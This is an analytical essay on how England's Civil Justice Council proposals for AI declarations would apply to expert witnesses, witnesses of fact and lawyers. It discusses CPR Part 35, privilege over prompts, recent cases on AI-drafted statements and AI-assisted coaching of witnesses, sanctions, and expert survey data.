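The accountant in the example would also have a prompt (the instruction typed into the AI), an output (the uncorrected spreadsheet) and perhaps a log of the whole exchange. Published accounts of the final report mention no duty to keep these records, attach them to the expert's report or hand them over. The interim report mentioned the disclosure of prompts only in discussing lawyers who use AI to search for relevant documents. It predicted arguments about whether these lawyers must disclose their prompts, how they tested and refined those prompts, and the sample documents they used, but said that no dispute was yet known to have needed a court's intervention.

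An opponent who wants more than the declaration contains can begin with written questions. Under rule 35.6, in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, a party may put questions about the report to the other side's expert or to a single joint expert. The questions must be proportionate. A party may ask them only once, within 28 days of receiving the report, and only to clarify it, unless the court or the other party allows more. The law firm Stewarts explains that "proportionate" was added later to stop parties from sending long and complex lists. The answers become part of the report. If the other side's expert doesn't answer, the court may prevent the party who instructed that expert from relying on the evidence or recovering the expert's fees.

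"How did you select the 100 invoices?" and "What prompt did you use?" are clearly requests for clarification. A demand for every log the accountant generated over six weeks looks more like a request for documents, and the accountant could reasonably object that it goes beyond clarification or is disproportionate. These limits make the quality of the declaration important. An opponent who reads only that "AI was used" may have to use their one set of questions to find out what the AI did, and would need permission or agreement to ask follow-up questions.

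Under rule 35.9, the court can also order a party to write down and serve information that it has access to but that is not reasonably available to the other side. The document must give enough detail of the underlying facts, tests and assumptions for the other side to assess the information's significance. A judge could use this power to obtain an account of the prompts and checks without requiring the raw log. However, the rule applies only to information that a party has access to, and it is uncertain whether that includes a log held in the expert's own account with a software company.

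Rule 35.10 complicates the position of prompts. An expert's report must state the substance of all material instructions on which it is based. Those instructions are not privileged, so the party cannot withhold them from the other side on grounds of legal confidentiality. But under rule 35.10(4), the court will not order disclosure of a specific document containing the instructions, or let the other side question the expert about them in court, unless there are reasonable grounds to think that the report's summary of them is inaccurate or incomplete.

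Whether this protection covers a prompt probably depends on who wrote it. If the solicitors tell the accountant to use a particular prompt, it is part of the accountant's instructions and the rule applies. If the accountant writes the prompt, it is an instruction to software, and the rule seems to be about instructions to the expert. The prompt would then fall outside the rule, so it would have neither the protection against disclosure nor the automatic loss of privilege. If the accountant pasted the solicitors' letter into the prompt, it would be partly instructions to the expert and partly instructions to the software.

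Outside rule 35.10, the ordinary law of privilege applies. According to the Expert Witness Institute, communications between solicitors and the experts they instruct are generally privileged. A chatbot is not a solicitor, and none of the published guidance or commentary on the CJC's proposals settles whether an expert's exchange with one while preparing evidence is privileged.

New Law Journal (2024) describes a comparable dispute about an aide-memoire connected with an expert's evidence. The court had not seen the document and could not tell whether it formed part of the expert's instructions, so it had no power to order disclosure under rule 35.10. But neither that rule nor, on the facts, privilege prevented the other side from cross-examining the expert about communications that went beyond the factual basis for the opinion. Doubts about the expert's independence gave the other side a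 proper reason to ask. By analogy, a barrister might be able to question an expert about an AI log even if the court could not order its disclosure under that rule. That would not help in the many smaller claims where the expert never comes to court.

A false or incomplete AI declaration would not by itself remove the protection in rule 35.10(4), because the rule's exception applies only when the summary of the instructions is defective. The drafters could create a similar exception for the declaration, so that experts could be required to produce their logs only if there were reasonable grounds to doubt it. That would spare the parties from exchanging thousands of pages in routine cases.

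The declaration would work only if experts kept records of how they used AI. Simmons & Simmons advise keeping a written record of the key steps. Experts' records have been disputed before, and the Expert Witness Institute indexes a 2021 case, Dana UK Axle v Freudenberg, under both the retention of investigation records and the disclosure of documents relied upon. Some experts may hesitate to keep full logs for fear of having to disclose them. Reed Smith warn, in a note about witness statements, that using AI may expose a person to a wider and more intrusive investigation. But a generative model may not produce the same output twice, so an expert who deletes the original may be unable to show how they reached a figure. The accountant would do well to keep the prompt, the list of the 100 invoices and the spreadsheet as it was before the two corrections.

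## Why witnesses of fact and lawyers face different requirements

The CJC recommends an AI declaration for experts and a stricter one for witnesses of fact, but no declaration for lawyers drafting statements of case or skeleton arguments.

| Who | Document | What they would declare about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Witness of fact | Witness statement | That no AI tool generated or influenced its substantive content |
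| Expert witness | Expert report | That AI did generate or influence its substantive content, where it did, with enough detail to test the evidence |
| Lawyer | Statement of case or skeleton argument | Nothing |

Every witness of fact would apparently have to make the declaration, even one who has never used a chatbot. By contrast, an expert's report without a declaration would imply that AI had not affected its substance.

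Under the Civil Justice Council's interim proposals, the lawyer who helped prepare a trial witness statement would have made the declaration. According to Legal Futures and Carolino, the final version requires the witness to make it instead. The witness knows best whether the statement matches their memory, but may not know how the solicitor's office drafted it. If a trainee ran the interview notes through a chatbot, the witness could sign a false declaration in good faith. Solicitors would therefore need to tell witnesses what software the office had used.

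The declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool, Carolino notes, so a witness could still dictate a statement to transcription software.

### The argument for treating witnesses of fact and experts differently

The CJC's reasons for the contrast can be set out in five steps:

1. A court hears a witness of fact because that person remembers something relevant to the dispute.
2. The rules want that memory in the witness's own words.
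3. AI can change what those words mean without anyone noticing.
4. A court hears an expert for their method and reasoning, which can properly involve tools.
5. Once the expert explains how they used a tool, the other side can test the result.

If all five are true, it makes sense to keep AI out of a witness's recollection but let experts use it openly in their analysis. The Civil Justice Council drew this contrast in its interim report, writing that if the expert properly identifies and explains the use of AI, "the nature of the expert's evidence may properly include AI generated material".

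Paragraph 18 of Practice Direction 32 (PD 32), which supplements the general rules on evidence, requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The White Book, the standard commentary on the CPR, concludes that this and related rules generally appear to rule out drafting a statement with generative AI.

Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear mainly commercial and property disputes. A lawyer may take primary responsibility for drafting the statement, but its content should come from the record or notes of what the witness said and not go beyond them. The lawyer should avoid leading questions, such as "He was speeding, wasn't he?", and must sign a certificate. The law firm Dechert adds that those preparing a statement must avoid, so far as possible, any practice that might alter the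 witness's recollection.

PD 57AC thus protects both the witness's words and the memory behind them. A careful solicitor can improve the English of a statement while keeping the memory accurate, and a witness whose memory is distorted can still describe it entirely in their own words. The CJC's declaration mainly concerns the words in the statement.

### Lawyers already write many witness statements

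Many witness statements are only loosely in the witness's "own words". The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, point out that no rule expressly requires witnesses to type or draft their own statements. Police officers write statements from what witnesses tell them, and lawyers commonly help with drafting and may suggest covering a relevant point the witness has left out. On their account, the statement needs to accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, keep to the facts, and go to the witness to read before they adopt and sign it.

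Lawyers can spoil evidence without using software. In JD Wetherspoon v Harris, a 2013 case that Dolan and Hill discuss, the judge found that parts of a witness statement were argument and commentary and should be struck out as an abuse. The CJC's declaration would do nothing about such a statement. Suppose a driver tells a solicitor, "I think he was going quite fast", and the solicitor writes, "The defendant was travelling at excessive speed." The new sentence drops the doubt and adds a judgement about what speed was safe. The driver could truthfully declare that no AI had influenced the statement if the solicitor wrote that sentence unaided, but not if a chatbot wrote it.

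There are some reasons to treat the chatbot more strictly than the solicitor. The solicitor heard the driver, could ask what "quite fast" meant, and owes professional duties to the court. A chatbot given only the driver's sentence can produce only a guess at its meaning. AI also makes rewriting cheap and available to witnesses who have no solicitor. But the own-words rule should restrain both. The Civil Justice Council recognised this when it considered a lawyer who uses AI to find a better way of expressing what a witness said, "just as he or she might decide to make such improvements themselves", and thought this went beyond what PD 57AC appears to permit.

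The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorised Garfield AI, an English law firm that uses AI, to handle small claims of up to £10,000. In May 2026 the firm won at trial in a dispute over a freelancer's unpaid fees. The law firm CMS reports that a barrister argued the case but Garfield AI did the background work, including preparing the witness statements. The requirements for statements are much looser in small claims, and published accounts of the CJC's final report don't say whether its declaration would apply there. If it did, Garfield AI's clients could make the declaration only when their statements kept to what they had told the software.

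### Whether anyone can tell what AI changed

The High Court considered AI-assisted witness statements in April 2026 in Godwin v Godwin, a dispute between two brothers over how to lay their father's body to rest. One brother and his former wife said they had written their own first drafts and then used ChatGPT for grammar, spelling and presentation. According to CMS, they claimed ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words. But they had not given the court the drafts, so the judge could not check. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the parties were litigants in person. There may therefore have been no solicitor's interview notes to compare with the statements either.

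The statements described ChatGPT as a "digital assistant". The judge found the phrase unconventional and could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied it. He was not sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so he approached their evidence cautiously. The CJC's declaration would not have resolved his doubt, because both witnesses could have signed it based on the same account, and he still could not have checked that account without the drafts.

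Sometimes a statement's style shows that AI wrote it. In the criminal case R v Gibson, a police officer put a victim's interview transcript into Microsoft Copilot and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to obtain the highest sentence. The sentencing judge apparently recognised that AI had written the statement and relied only on facts the victim had given in interview. Dolan and Hill report that the Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" in September 2026 but found that the statement had not increased the sentence.

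Gibson was an extreme case. A missing "I think" would be much harder to spot than a passage written to make a judge cry. The interview helped the court most, because the court could compare the facts in the statement with what the victim had originally said. In Godwin there was nothing to compare. The Civil Justice Council had warned in its interim report that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless there was a requirement to keep records, notes or audio of the interview. A duty to keep the first draft would do more to expose changes than a declaration alone.

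If the first draft survives, a witness of fact could in theory disclose the AI use, as an expert does. Dolan and Hill mention that House of Lords committees have recently adopted a statement of this kind for written evidence. The driver might declare that ChatGPT rewrote four paragraphs and attach the originals, so that the other side could see every change.

But any change in the driver's memory would be invisible. Someone who reads "excessive speed" several times before trial may come to remember the car as faster than it seemed on the day. An opponent can check an expert's calculation by rerunning it without the faulty software, but nobody can check the driver's memory by repeating the collision. This is the best reason for asking witnesses of fact to keep AI out of their statements, and it applies equally to a solicitor's overconfident draft.

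### The trial halted over a witness's use of AI

AI can also affect a witness's evidence after the statement is finished. *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court stopped after it emerged that the complainant had used AI to prepare. The complainant was the only prosecution witness and a witness of fact, not an expert. The CJC's proposal would not have applied because the trial was criminal.

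During the trial in *R v FGD* (2026), a download of the complainant's phone revealed two documents containing a summary of the complainant's recollection of the night and 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. According to the introduction, the material would show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the Court of Appeal proceeded on the basis that it had.

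The trial judge decided that this was coaching, which is forbidden, and that a fair trial was now impossible. The defence had argued that nobody could tell which answers were the complainant's own. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed that witnesses may not be coached by any means, but reversed the decision to stop the case and ordered a retrial.

The appeal judges gave two main reasons. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview, apparently recorded years before they turned to AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The appeal judges called this earlier evidence "uncontaminated", though So attributes the description to the trial judge, who they thought had not considered the point. They also observed that coaching usually happens in private, whereas everything the AI had provided was on record and the jury could read it. However, the judges did not know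 what prompts the complainant had typed.

The case therefore suggests that AI's influence on a witness can sometimes be traced. It also reveals a limit to the CJC's declaration. In a civil case, a witness normally signs a statement well before trial, and it stands as their main evidence. They could truthfully declare that AI had not influenced it, then spend the week before trial rehearsing answers with a chatbot. The ban on coaching would still apply, since it covers civil as well as criminal proceedings (Simmons & Simmons, *Court warns of witness coaching by AI*, 2026), but the declaration would not reveal the rehearsal.

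The Court of Appeal said that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that a court might have to consider excluding evidence in an extreme case. The judges thought the case "unlikely to be an isolated example". They noted the CJC's consultation and suggested that the police, prosecutors and the committee that makes criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases.

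### Experts also report what they saw

The contrast between memory and method is less clear for experts, because their reports often contain both. A surgeon may record how far a claimant can bend her back, or an engineer may inspect a cracked beam the day before builders replace it. These are personal observations, and AI can distort them just as it can distort a driver's account. A chatbot tidying the surgeon's notes could change an important fact by turning "some stiffness" into "marked stiffness".

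Explaining the AI use may not be enough when an expert reports their own observations. The other side can repeat a calculation or reread an article, but it can't inspect a beam that has been scrapped, and a claimant's back may have improved since the surgeon saw her. The reasons for keeping AI out of a witness's recollection therefore also apply to an expert's observations, although the CJC's test would let the expert use AI and declare it.

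A complete ban on AI in experts' observations would go too far. Software that measures a crack from a photograph may be more accurate than the engineer's eye, and anyone can measure the photograph again. The risk is greatest when AI rewrites an observation that has no other record. An expert who keeps the original notes or dictation and mentions them in the declaration gives the other side something to compare, as the police interview did in Gibson.

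### Witnesses who are part expert

Some witnesses took part in the events they describe and also have specialist knowledge of the subject. The Civil Justice Council did not discuss these hybrid witnesses in its interim report, and published accounts of the final report don't state which declaration they would make. The existing rules suggest that a witness's role in the case matters more than their qualifications, because rule 35.2 defines an expert as a person "instructed to give or prepare expert evidence for the purpose of proceedings".

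A doctor who treated the claimant after the collision is a witness of fact when she describes the injuries she saw, so she would declare that AI had not generated or influenced her statement. If solicitors later instruct her, with the court's permission, to say how long the pain will last, she would be an expert for that purpose and would declare any use of AI that affected her opinion. She would be safest writing two documents, each with its own declaration if one is needed. In a single document, she might have to declare that AI had no influence on the substance and also explain the influence it had.

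The same reasoning applies to a factory's maintenance engineer who saw a machine fail. His technical knowledge helps him describe what happened, but it does not make him an expert under Part 35, so he would make the declaration for witnesses of fact. If the factory instructed him as an expert, he would make the expert's declaration, though his employment would raise questions about his independence.

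AI may have been part of the events that a witness describes. Suppose the engineer used AI to analyse vibration readings in March, and the results indicated that a bearing was failing. He ignored them and the machine broke in April. His statement must mention the AI's output, because the case may depend on what he knew. If "influenced" is read broadly, he could not declare that AI had no influence on the statement's content.

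Legal Futures describes a declaration that the statement "has not been prepared through the use of" an AI tool that affected its substance. The engineer could fairly make that declaration, because he used AI to monitor a machine and only later prepared his statement. The drafters should keep those words or say expressly that the declaration covers only AI used to prepare the statement.

They would also help with an objection from the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which represents claimants' lawyers. Legal Futures reported that APIL agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words and that AI should be limited to basic functions such as correcting grammar. But APIL was concerned about a compulsory declaration, partly because witnesses may rely on documents that were generated by AI. The treating doctor, for instance, might refresh her memory from clinic notes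 that AI transcribed two years earlier. If AI only produced those notes, she has not used it to prepare her statement. But if it wrote "left knee" when she said "right knee", and she no longer remembers the appointment, her statement will repeat the error even though she has declared that AI had no influence on it. She could reduce the risk by saying that she relied on the notes and explaining how they were made.

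A solicitor can also be a witness. According to Legal Futures, a statement that a solicitor prepares and signs as a legal representative would not need the declaration unless the solicitor gives it as a witness of fact. A solicitor who watched a client sign a disputed contract would clearly be a witness of fact. A solicitor who explains why a document reached the court late is harder to classify, because the explanation may combine the history of the case with the solicitor's own memory of what happened.

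### Why lawyers make no declaration

The Civil Justice Council's main reason for exempting statements of case and skeleton arguments from an AI declaration is that a lawyer is already responsible for them. Solicitors and barristers must act with honesty and integrity, must not mislead the court, and must advance only properly arguable points. These duties apply whether a lawyer, a pupil barrister or a chatbot wrote the first draft. The Council was also concerned that a declaration going beyond an acknowledgement of responsibility would raise more questions for the court and add to delays.

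Lawyers' duties don't prevent every error. CMS reports that in May 2026 a court identified the law firm Pinsent Masons as having relied on AI-generated content that included hallucinations, and then on an AI-generated letter explaining the mistake. But the court knew who was responsible, and declaring the firm's use of AI would not have made the content correct. The Bar Council agreed with the exemption, while the Law Society leaned towards more transparency.

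The exemption must rest on more than professional responsibility, because the interim proposals would have required the same solicitors, with the same duties to the court, to make declarations about trial witness statements. It also depends on the type of document. The Civil Justice Council explained that declarations were essentially for cases in which somebody had used AI "to generate evidence on which the court is being asked to rely". Skeleton arguments are not evidence, and a judge can look up the cases they cite. Statements of case contain allegations of fact, which someone must verify with a statement of truth, but the party must still prove at trial any facts the other side disputes.

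Experts in regulated professions might argue that they deserve the same exemption. The Civil Justice Council acknowledged that professional bodies often regulate experts, and the General Medical Council, for example, can end a surgeon's career. But a regulator normally acts after someone has noticed a problem, and undeclared AI use in a surgeon's report may go unnoticed.

Exempting experts who belong to a professional body would also undermine the CJC's aim of keeping opposing experts on an equal footing. In a dispute over a painting, a chartered surveyor who also values art might say nothing about AI, while an unregulated dealer on the other side would have to explain using the same valuation software. The dealer's side could not learn from the surveyor's professional membership how the surveyor had reached a figure of £40,000.

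## How the declaration fits experts' existing duties to the court

Experts owe duties to the court whether or not a professional body regulates them. Under rule 35.3, as published by the Ministry of Justice, an expert must help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. A surgeon therefore couldn't hide AI use from a judge who asked about it, even if the claimant's solicitors didn't want it disclosed. It is less clear what the surgeon must disclose if nobody asks.

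### Independence and The Ikarian Reefer

The standard list of experts' duties comes from The Ikarian Reefer, a 1993 case about whether shipowners had deliberately run their ship aground and set fire to it for the insurance money. Mr Justice Cresswell thought some of the experts had misunderstood their role and that this had lengthened the trial, so he set out what the law expected of them:

1. The evidence should be, and should be seen to be, the expert's independent product.
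2. The expert should give objective, unbiased opinions within their expertise and never argue a party's case.
3. The expert should state the facts and assumptions behind an opinion, and consider facts that count against it.
4. The expert should say when a question falls outside their expertise.
5. An expert who has too little data should say that the opinion is only provisional.
6. An expert who changes their mind on a material point after the parties exchange reports should tell the other side promptly and, where appropriate, the court.
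7. The other side should receive any photographs, calculations, analyses or measurements that the report refers to when the parties exchange reports.

Most of this list now appears, in similar words, in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*. The duty of independence is older and comes from the 1981 case Whitehouse v Jordan, which Radley-Gardner quotes in *The Rights and Wrongs of Expert Evidence*. The House of Lords was concerned that lawyers had helped to write a medical report, and said that expert evidence should be "uninfluenced as to form or content by the exigencies of litigation".

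Using a chatbot doesn't automatically breach this duty, because a chatbot is not one of the exigencies of litigation. But a solicitor could use AI to put pressure on an expert. The Law Gazette reported in November 2025 that a solicitor who instructed one expert in Bond Solon's survey had insisted on supplying a draft report written by AI. Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge, called this "a gross breach of duty on the part of the solicitor". He was also troubled that 14% of the experts said they would accept such an instruction.

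An expert can also bias an AI's output without a solicitor's help. An expert meets the test of independence in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) if they would give the same opinion on the same instructions from another party. A surgeon who types "explain why the collision caused this back pain" has asked for one side of the argument. Asking the opposite question as well would show how much the answer depended on the prompt.

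The duty to supply calculations and analyses could help an opponent obtain AI output. Rule 31.14 also lets a party apply to inspect a document mentioned in an expert's report, subject to the protection for instructions in rule 35.10(4). Both depend on the report mentioning the document, so the other side can't use either to obtain the AI's spreadsheet if the accountant's report never refers to it.

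### What a report must already disclose

Paragraph 3.2 of PD 35 lists what every expert report must contain. None of its items mentions AI, but several could cover it.

| What the report must give | Example of AI use | Must the expert already disclose the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Literature or other material relied on | A surgeon relies on an AI summary of medical records | Probably |
| Which facts are within the expert's own knowledge | The summary supplies the date of an earlier injury | No, only that the surgeon doesn't know the date first-hand |
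| Who carried out any test or measurement, and whether the expert supervised it | Software measures cracks in photographs | Unclear |
| The range of opinion, and reasons for the expert's own | A chatbot suggests one of the reasons | No |
| Any qualification to the opinion | An accountant has checked 100 of 1,200 AI-read invoices | Usually, to explain the qualification |

The requirement to give details of "literature or other material" relied on comes closest to the CJC's declaration. If the surgeon read only the AI summary, that summary is material the opinion depends on. The duty would probably not cover a summary used only as an index to the records, or an AI search used only to find papers for the surgeon to read. The 2014 guidance also calls for details of any opinions of other people that experts cite without verifying.

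Separating first-hand facts from other facts reveals much less about AI use. A surgeon usually knows a claimant's medical history only from records, so the report will attribute it to them. The attribution is the same whether the surgeon read 3,000 pages or used a chatbot to read them. Readers can tell that the surgeon didn't witness the earlier injury, but not that the surgeon used software to choose which injuries to include.

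The requirement about tests and measurements is worded for work done by a person. Experts must state in the report who did the work, give "the qualifications of that person" and say whether they supervised it. If an engineer's assistant measured the cracks in 300 photographs, the engineer would have to identify the assistant. If software measured them, the engineer could argue that they took the measurements themselves, with the software as a tool, like a ruler. They could then name themselves in the report and leave out the software. Under the 2014 guidance, experts are also asked to state the method they used in scientific or technical tests, which partly fills this gap.

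According to The Transparency Project, the judge in Cornwall County Council v M interpreted a duty to account for third-party involvement in a report as one that could cover AI. That duty comes from the family courts' practice direction. A civil judge might interpret PD 35 as broadly, but its reference to a person's qualifications makes this harder.

Where experts in a field disagree, an expert must summarise the range of opinion in the report and give reasons for their own view, but needn't explain how they came to think of those reasons. A surgeon who adopts a good argument from a chatbot can present it in the same way as one from a colleague. The surgeon must still believe it, because experts sign a statement of truth confirming that the opinions in the report are their "true and complete professional opinions", and they can't honestly confirm that about a conclusion they have never considered.

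The duty to qualify an opinion already covers much of what the accountant's example declaration contained. Under the present rules, the accountant should say that the total overcharge is uncertain while 1,100 invoices remain unchecked. The accountant would struggle to explain why the totals might be wrong without mentioning how AI had read the invoices.

### Which part of the declaration is new

Experts already have to disclose the material they relied on and the limits of their opinion, which will often mean disclosing AI. To that extent, the CJC's declaration restates existing law. It would also add a duty to say that AI was involved even when the present rules require only a reason, a source or the name of the person responsible. This duty would cover the argument the surgeon adopted from a chatbot and the software the engineer used to measure cracks. If the committee required experts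 to confirm that AI was appropriate for the task, that would also be new.

The declaration would overlap heavily with the existing duty to list material relied on if "influenced" is read narrowly, but a wide reading would require experts to disclose many influences that they may now leave out.

The CJC plans to add good practice on AI to the 2014 guidance. Experts must state in every report that they are aware of the requirements of that guidance, so they would also be confirming that they knew about the AI guidelines.

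### Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's speech

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave her speech at the Bond Solon conference on 6 November 2026, the date announced in the Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026). She told experts that AI "has not changed and will not change" their duties to the court. According to So, she listed those duties as independence, objectivity, transparency and professional competence.

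Smith said the key risk was "the erosion of independent judgment", with experts outsourcing their opinions to AI and losing their integrity as a result. A declaration can expose this but can't prevent it. A surgeon who admits copying a chatbot's prognosis still hasn't given the court their own opinion. Erosion may also be gradual. An expert who consults a chatbot before forming a view may find it hard to say afterwards what they would have thought on their own. Writing down a provisional opinion first would protect the expert's judgment and leave a record of what the AI changed.

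Smith advised disclosing now, before any rule requires it, any tools that might "directly or even indirectly" generate or influence an expert's evidence. The word "indirectly" does not appear in press accounts of the recommendation, so she may have been advising more disclosure than the CJC wants to require, or she may read "influenced" broadly.

The discussion she recommended with instructing solicitors should settle which tasks the expert will give to AI, which documents may go into it, who will check the output and what the expert will write about it in the report. Solicitors could also use the discussion to explain the expert's duties. In ICI v Merit Merrell, quoted in the Expert Witness Institute's *English courts send a message to experts and their instructing solicitors*, Mr Justice Fraser said that solicitors must explain these duties to any expert who doesn't know them, however small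 the claim.

Solicitors can refuse to let an expert use AI, but giving permission doesn't release the expert from the duty to the court. Suppose they let an expert surgeon use an AI summary of the medical records and then ask the surgeon not to mention it. If the surgeon relied on the summary, the duty to list it overrides the solicitors' request.

An expert who can't resolve such a disagreement may ask the court for directions under rule 35.14. Unless the court orders otherwise, the expert must send the proposed request to the instructing party at least seven days before filing it, and to the other parties at least four days before. This existing procedure would work for a question about AI, though few experts will want to take a dispute with their own client's solicitors to a judge.

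### Guidance from professional bodies

The Academy of Experts published its guidance on 30 January 2026, before the CJC's interim report. Minesh Tanna of Simmons & Simmons led the project. Its starting point is that experts remain responsible for their work and can't use AI as a substitute for their own opinion. The guidance then sorts uses by risk:

- **Prohibited uses** include any that break the law, the expert's contract or the expert's duties. Handing the whole job to an AI tool is the main example.
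- **High-risk uses** include generating an opinion or other substantive content, carrying out analysis on which the opinion will depend, and recreating scenarios, such as what would have happened without the accident.
- **Low-risk uses** include research, correcting grammar, organising documents, and summarising them where the summary is unlikely to amount to material analysis.

These categories affect what experts tell their solicitors. If the contract doesn't cover AI use, experts should disclose a high-risk use and make sure nobody objects before they start. They may not need to disclose a low-risk use, but should be ready to explain it in cross-examination. Smith's advice, as reported, has no exception for low-risk uses.

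Using AI for research is normally low-risk, but the Academy warns that it may become high-risk if the expert knows nothing about the subject. For example, a spinal surgeon can spot a poor selection of recent papers on spinal surgery, but may not notice that the leading study is missing from a selection on a rare blood disorder.

The Academy also wants experts to be "slow to conclude that they are not using AI" when software behaves in a sophisticated way. This caution would help an expert who later had to make the CJC's declaration. Lord Neuberger, a former President of the Supreme Court, wrote in the foreword that experts in some fields would soon face criticism for not using AI.

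Other bodies have their own guidance, which may conflict for experts who belong to more than one. Mosby (2026), in *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, asked members of the Expert Witness Institute whether AI guidance should be left to professional bodies, and what experts should do if two of their bodies disagreed. A chartered surveyor, for example, might belong to the Academy and also have to follow the AI standard that RICS, the surveyors' professional body, brought into effect on 9 March 2026. Neither body can relax a duty to the court, so a civil rule would at least give both surveyors in a case the same minimum.

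### Criticising an expert before there is a rule

Whether a court can fairly criticise an expert for not declaring AI use depends on what the expert left out. If a surgeon acting as an expert relied on an AI summary but their report implies that they read all the records, the report is misleading under long-standing rules. The surgeon can't excuse this by saying that the CJC's proposal isn't yet in force.

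It would be unfair to treat an expert's failure to declare AI use as a breach in itself. An engineer who used AI to find papers, then read them all and cited the ones they relied on, would have complied with PD 35, and research is low-risk under the Academy's guidance. A judge who criticised the engineer for making no declaration would be enforcing a rule that the rule committee hasn't made and that might not cover a literature search anyway. A conference speech also can't give every expert proper notice.

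A judge may still give the evidence less weight without blaming the expert. If nobody can work out how the engineer reached a figure, the figure is less persuasive, whatever the rules required. That weakens the client's case, which is a good practical reason to follow Smith's advice now.

Some experts may worry that disclosing their use of AI will expose them to criticism that the opposing expert avoids by saying nothing. This is a real disadvantage while disclosure is voluntary. Either side can reduce it by asking both experts the same short written question about AI, provided the question counts as clarifying the report. An expert who answers falsely deserves criticism, because an expert's overriding duty is to help the court.

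### Weight, exclusion and costs

The courts already have enough penalties for experts. Legal Futures reports that the guidance on sanctions planned for the new practice direction would cover only "existing sanctions", and accounts of the final report mention no new penalty for experts.

If an expert leaves out the declaration, the judge will most likely give the evidence less weight, because a judge can do that even if the expert broke no rule. The family judge in Cornwall, for instance, could not give considerable weight to an expert's evidence after AI had influenced a significant part of it. But a judge who accepts the expert's account of what the AI did might not reduce the weight at all.

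The court has a general power under rule 32.1 to exclude evidence that would otherwise be admissible, including an expert's. Reed Smith warn that improper or undisclosed AI use could lead to exclusion or to intrusive disclosure orders. But exclusion may destroy the case of a client who knew nothing about the AI. If the expert can still correct the omission with a short supplementary report, that will usually be more proportionate. Exclusion is more likely if the AI use is discovered during the trial, when the other side has no time to test the work again.

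Costs can fall on the client or the expert. Under rule 35.4(4), the court may limit how much of an expert's fee the client can recover from the other side. According to the 2014 guidance, the court may also reduce or disallow the fee itself. In Phillips v Symes (2004), the High Court decided that it could order an expert to pay costs personally for evidence given in flagrant, reckless disregard of their duties. Forgetting to mention an AI literature search would be far less serious than that.

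### Professional discipline and contempt

The Expert Witness Institute notes that most professionals who act as experts could face a complaint to their regulator or professional body. In 2006 the Court of Appeal held in General Medical Council v Meadow that giving evidence in court does not protect an expert from disciplinary proceedings. A regulator applies its own standards, so it could discipline a surveyor for using AI carelessly even if the surveyor had complied with PD 35. An art dealer who belongs to no professional body does not face this risk.

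Contempt of court is much more serious and much harder to prove. The contempt warning in the expert's statement of truth is based on rule 32.14. The person bringing the proceedings needs the court's permission and must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

An honest mistake isn't contempt under rule 32.14, so the psychiatrist who misses a transcription error isn't in contempt, but a reckless false statement can be. In Liverpool Victoria Insurance v Zafar (2019), a GP had reported that a claimant recovered soon after a car accident. At the solicitor's request, the GP revised the report to say that the pain would last for months, without examining the claimant again. The Court of Appeal said that an expert who doesn't care whether a statement is true is usually almost as culpable as one who lies. An expert who signs an AI-written opinion without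 reading it would be taking the same kind of risk.

An expert who volunteered a false declaration about AI could already be in contempt, because the statement of truth covers the whole report. Leaving out a declaration counts as a false statement only if the omission makes something else in the report untrue. That could happen now if an expert presents AI-supplied facts as their own observations.

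The effect of any change would depend on where the committee put the new wording. If the statement of truth confirmed that the expert had declared all relevant AI use, an expert who knowingly left some out would be signing a false statement. If the committee only added the declaration to the list of what a report must contain, leaving it out would break the practice direction but would not automatically make the statement of truth false. This choice matters to experts who are unsure what "influenced" means.

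### Liability to the client

Clients can sue their own experts for negligence because the Supreme Court removed experts' immunity from such claims in Jones v Kaney, decided in 2011 by five votes to two. Mr Jones, a motorcyclist injured by a drunk driver, had instructed the psychologist Dr Kaney. After a telephone discussion, the other side's expert drafted a joint statement that badly damaged Jones's claim, and Kaney signed it without changes. According to Jones, Kaney later admitted that the statement didn't reflect what the two experts had agreed. Jones settled for much less than he had hoped and sued Kaney.

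The alleged negligence in the case consisted largely of signing somebody else's words, and an expert who signs a chatbot's inaccurate summary could face a similar allegation. Sir Geoffrey Vos told the Expert Witness Institute in June that professionals who produce unreliable opinions or invented references are likely to be liable in negligence "whether they've used AI or not" (Mitra, 2026, *EWI Annual Conference 2026*). Vos also expected a forthcoming legal statement on AI liability to address professionals who are negligent because they failed to use AI.

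To claim against an expert, the client would have to prove that the expert fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused a loss, so a missing declaration would not be enough by itself. Suppose the accountant's AI misreads a £1,450 invoice as £145,000, and the judge finds the error at trial and rejects the whole calculation. The hotel might have recovered £60,000 with a competent report but now recovers nothing. It could claim that £60,000 from the accountant, but not the £143,550 that the mistake added, because the builder never owed that money.

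## Three cases in which experts used AI

A growing minority of experts use AI in their court work. The CJC's interim report cited a figure of 20% of 525 experts, from Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025). In the 2023 survey, according to the Law Gazette, 8% had used AI to produce reports and 70% said they did not intend to. Bond Solon appears not to have published a 2026 edition by early December, so the latest answers date from September 2025.

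### Who answered the survey

Bond Solon ran the 2025 survey online for three weeks with the Law Society Gazette, a magazine for solicitors. The company doesn't explain in the survey's introduction how it recruited respondents. In *Taking the temperature*, Solon described an early edition that polled people at the company's own conference, where 165 of the 353 attendees responded. If Bond Solon still finds respondents mainly through its conference and courses, the survey over-represents experts who pay for training. They may be more careful with AI than other experts, which would make the 20% figure too low, or more aware that they are using it, which would make the figure too high.

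If the 525 had been a random sample, the true share would probably lie between about 17% and 24%. But that range allows only for chance, not for the experts who ignored the survey or never heard of it.

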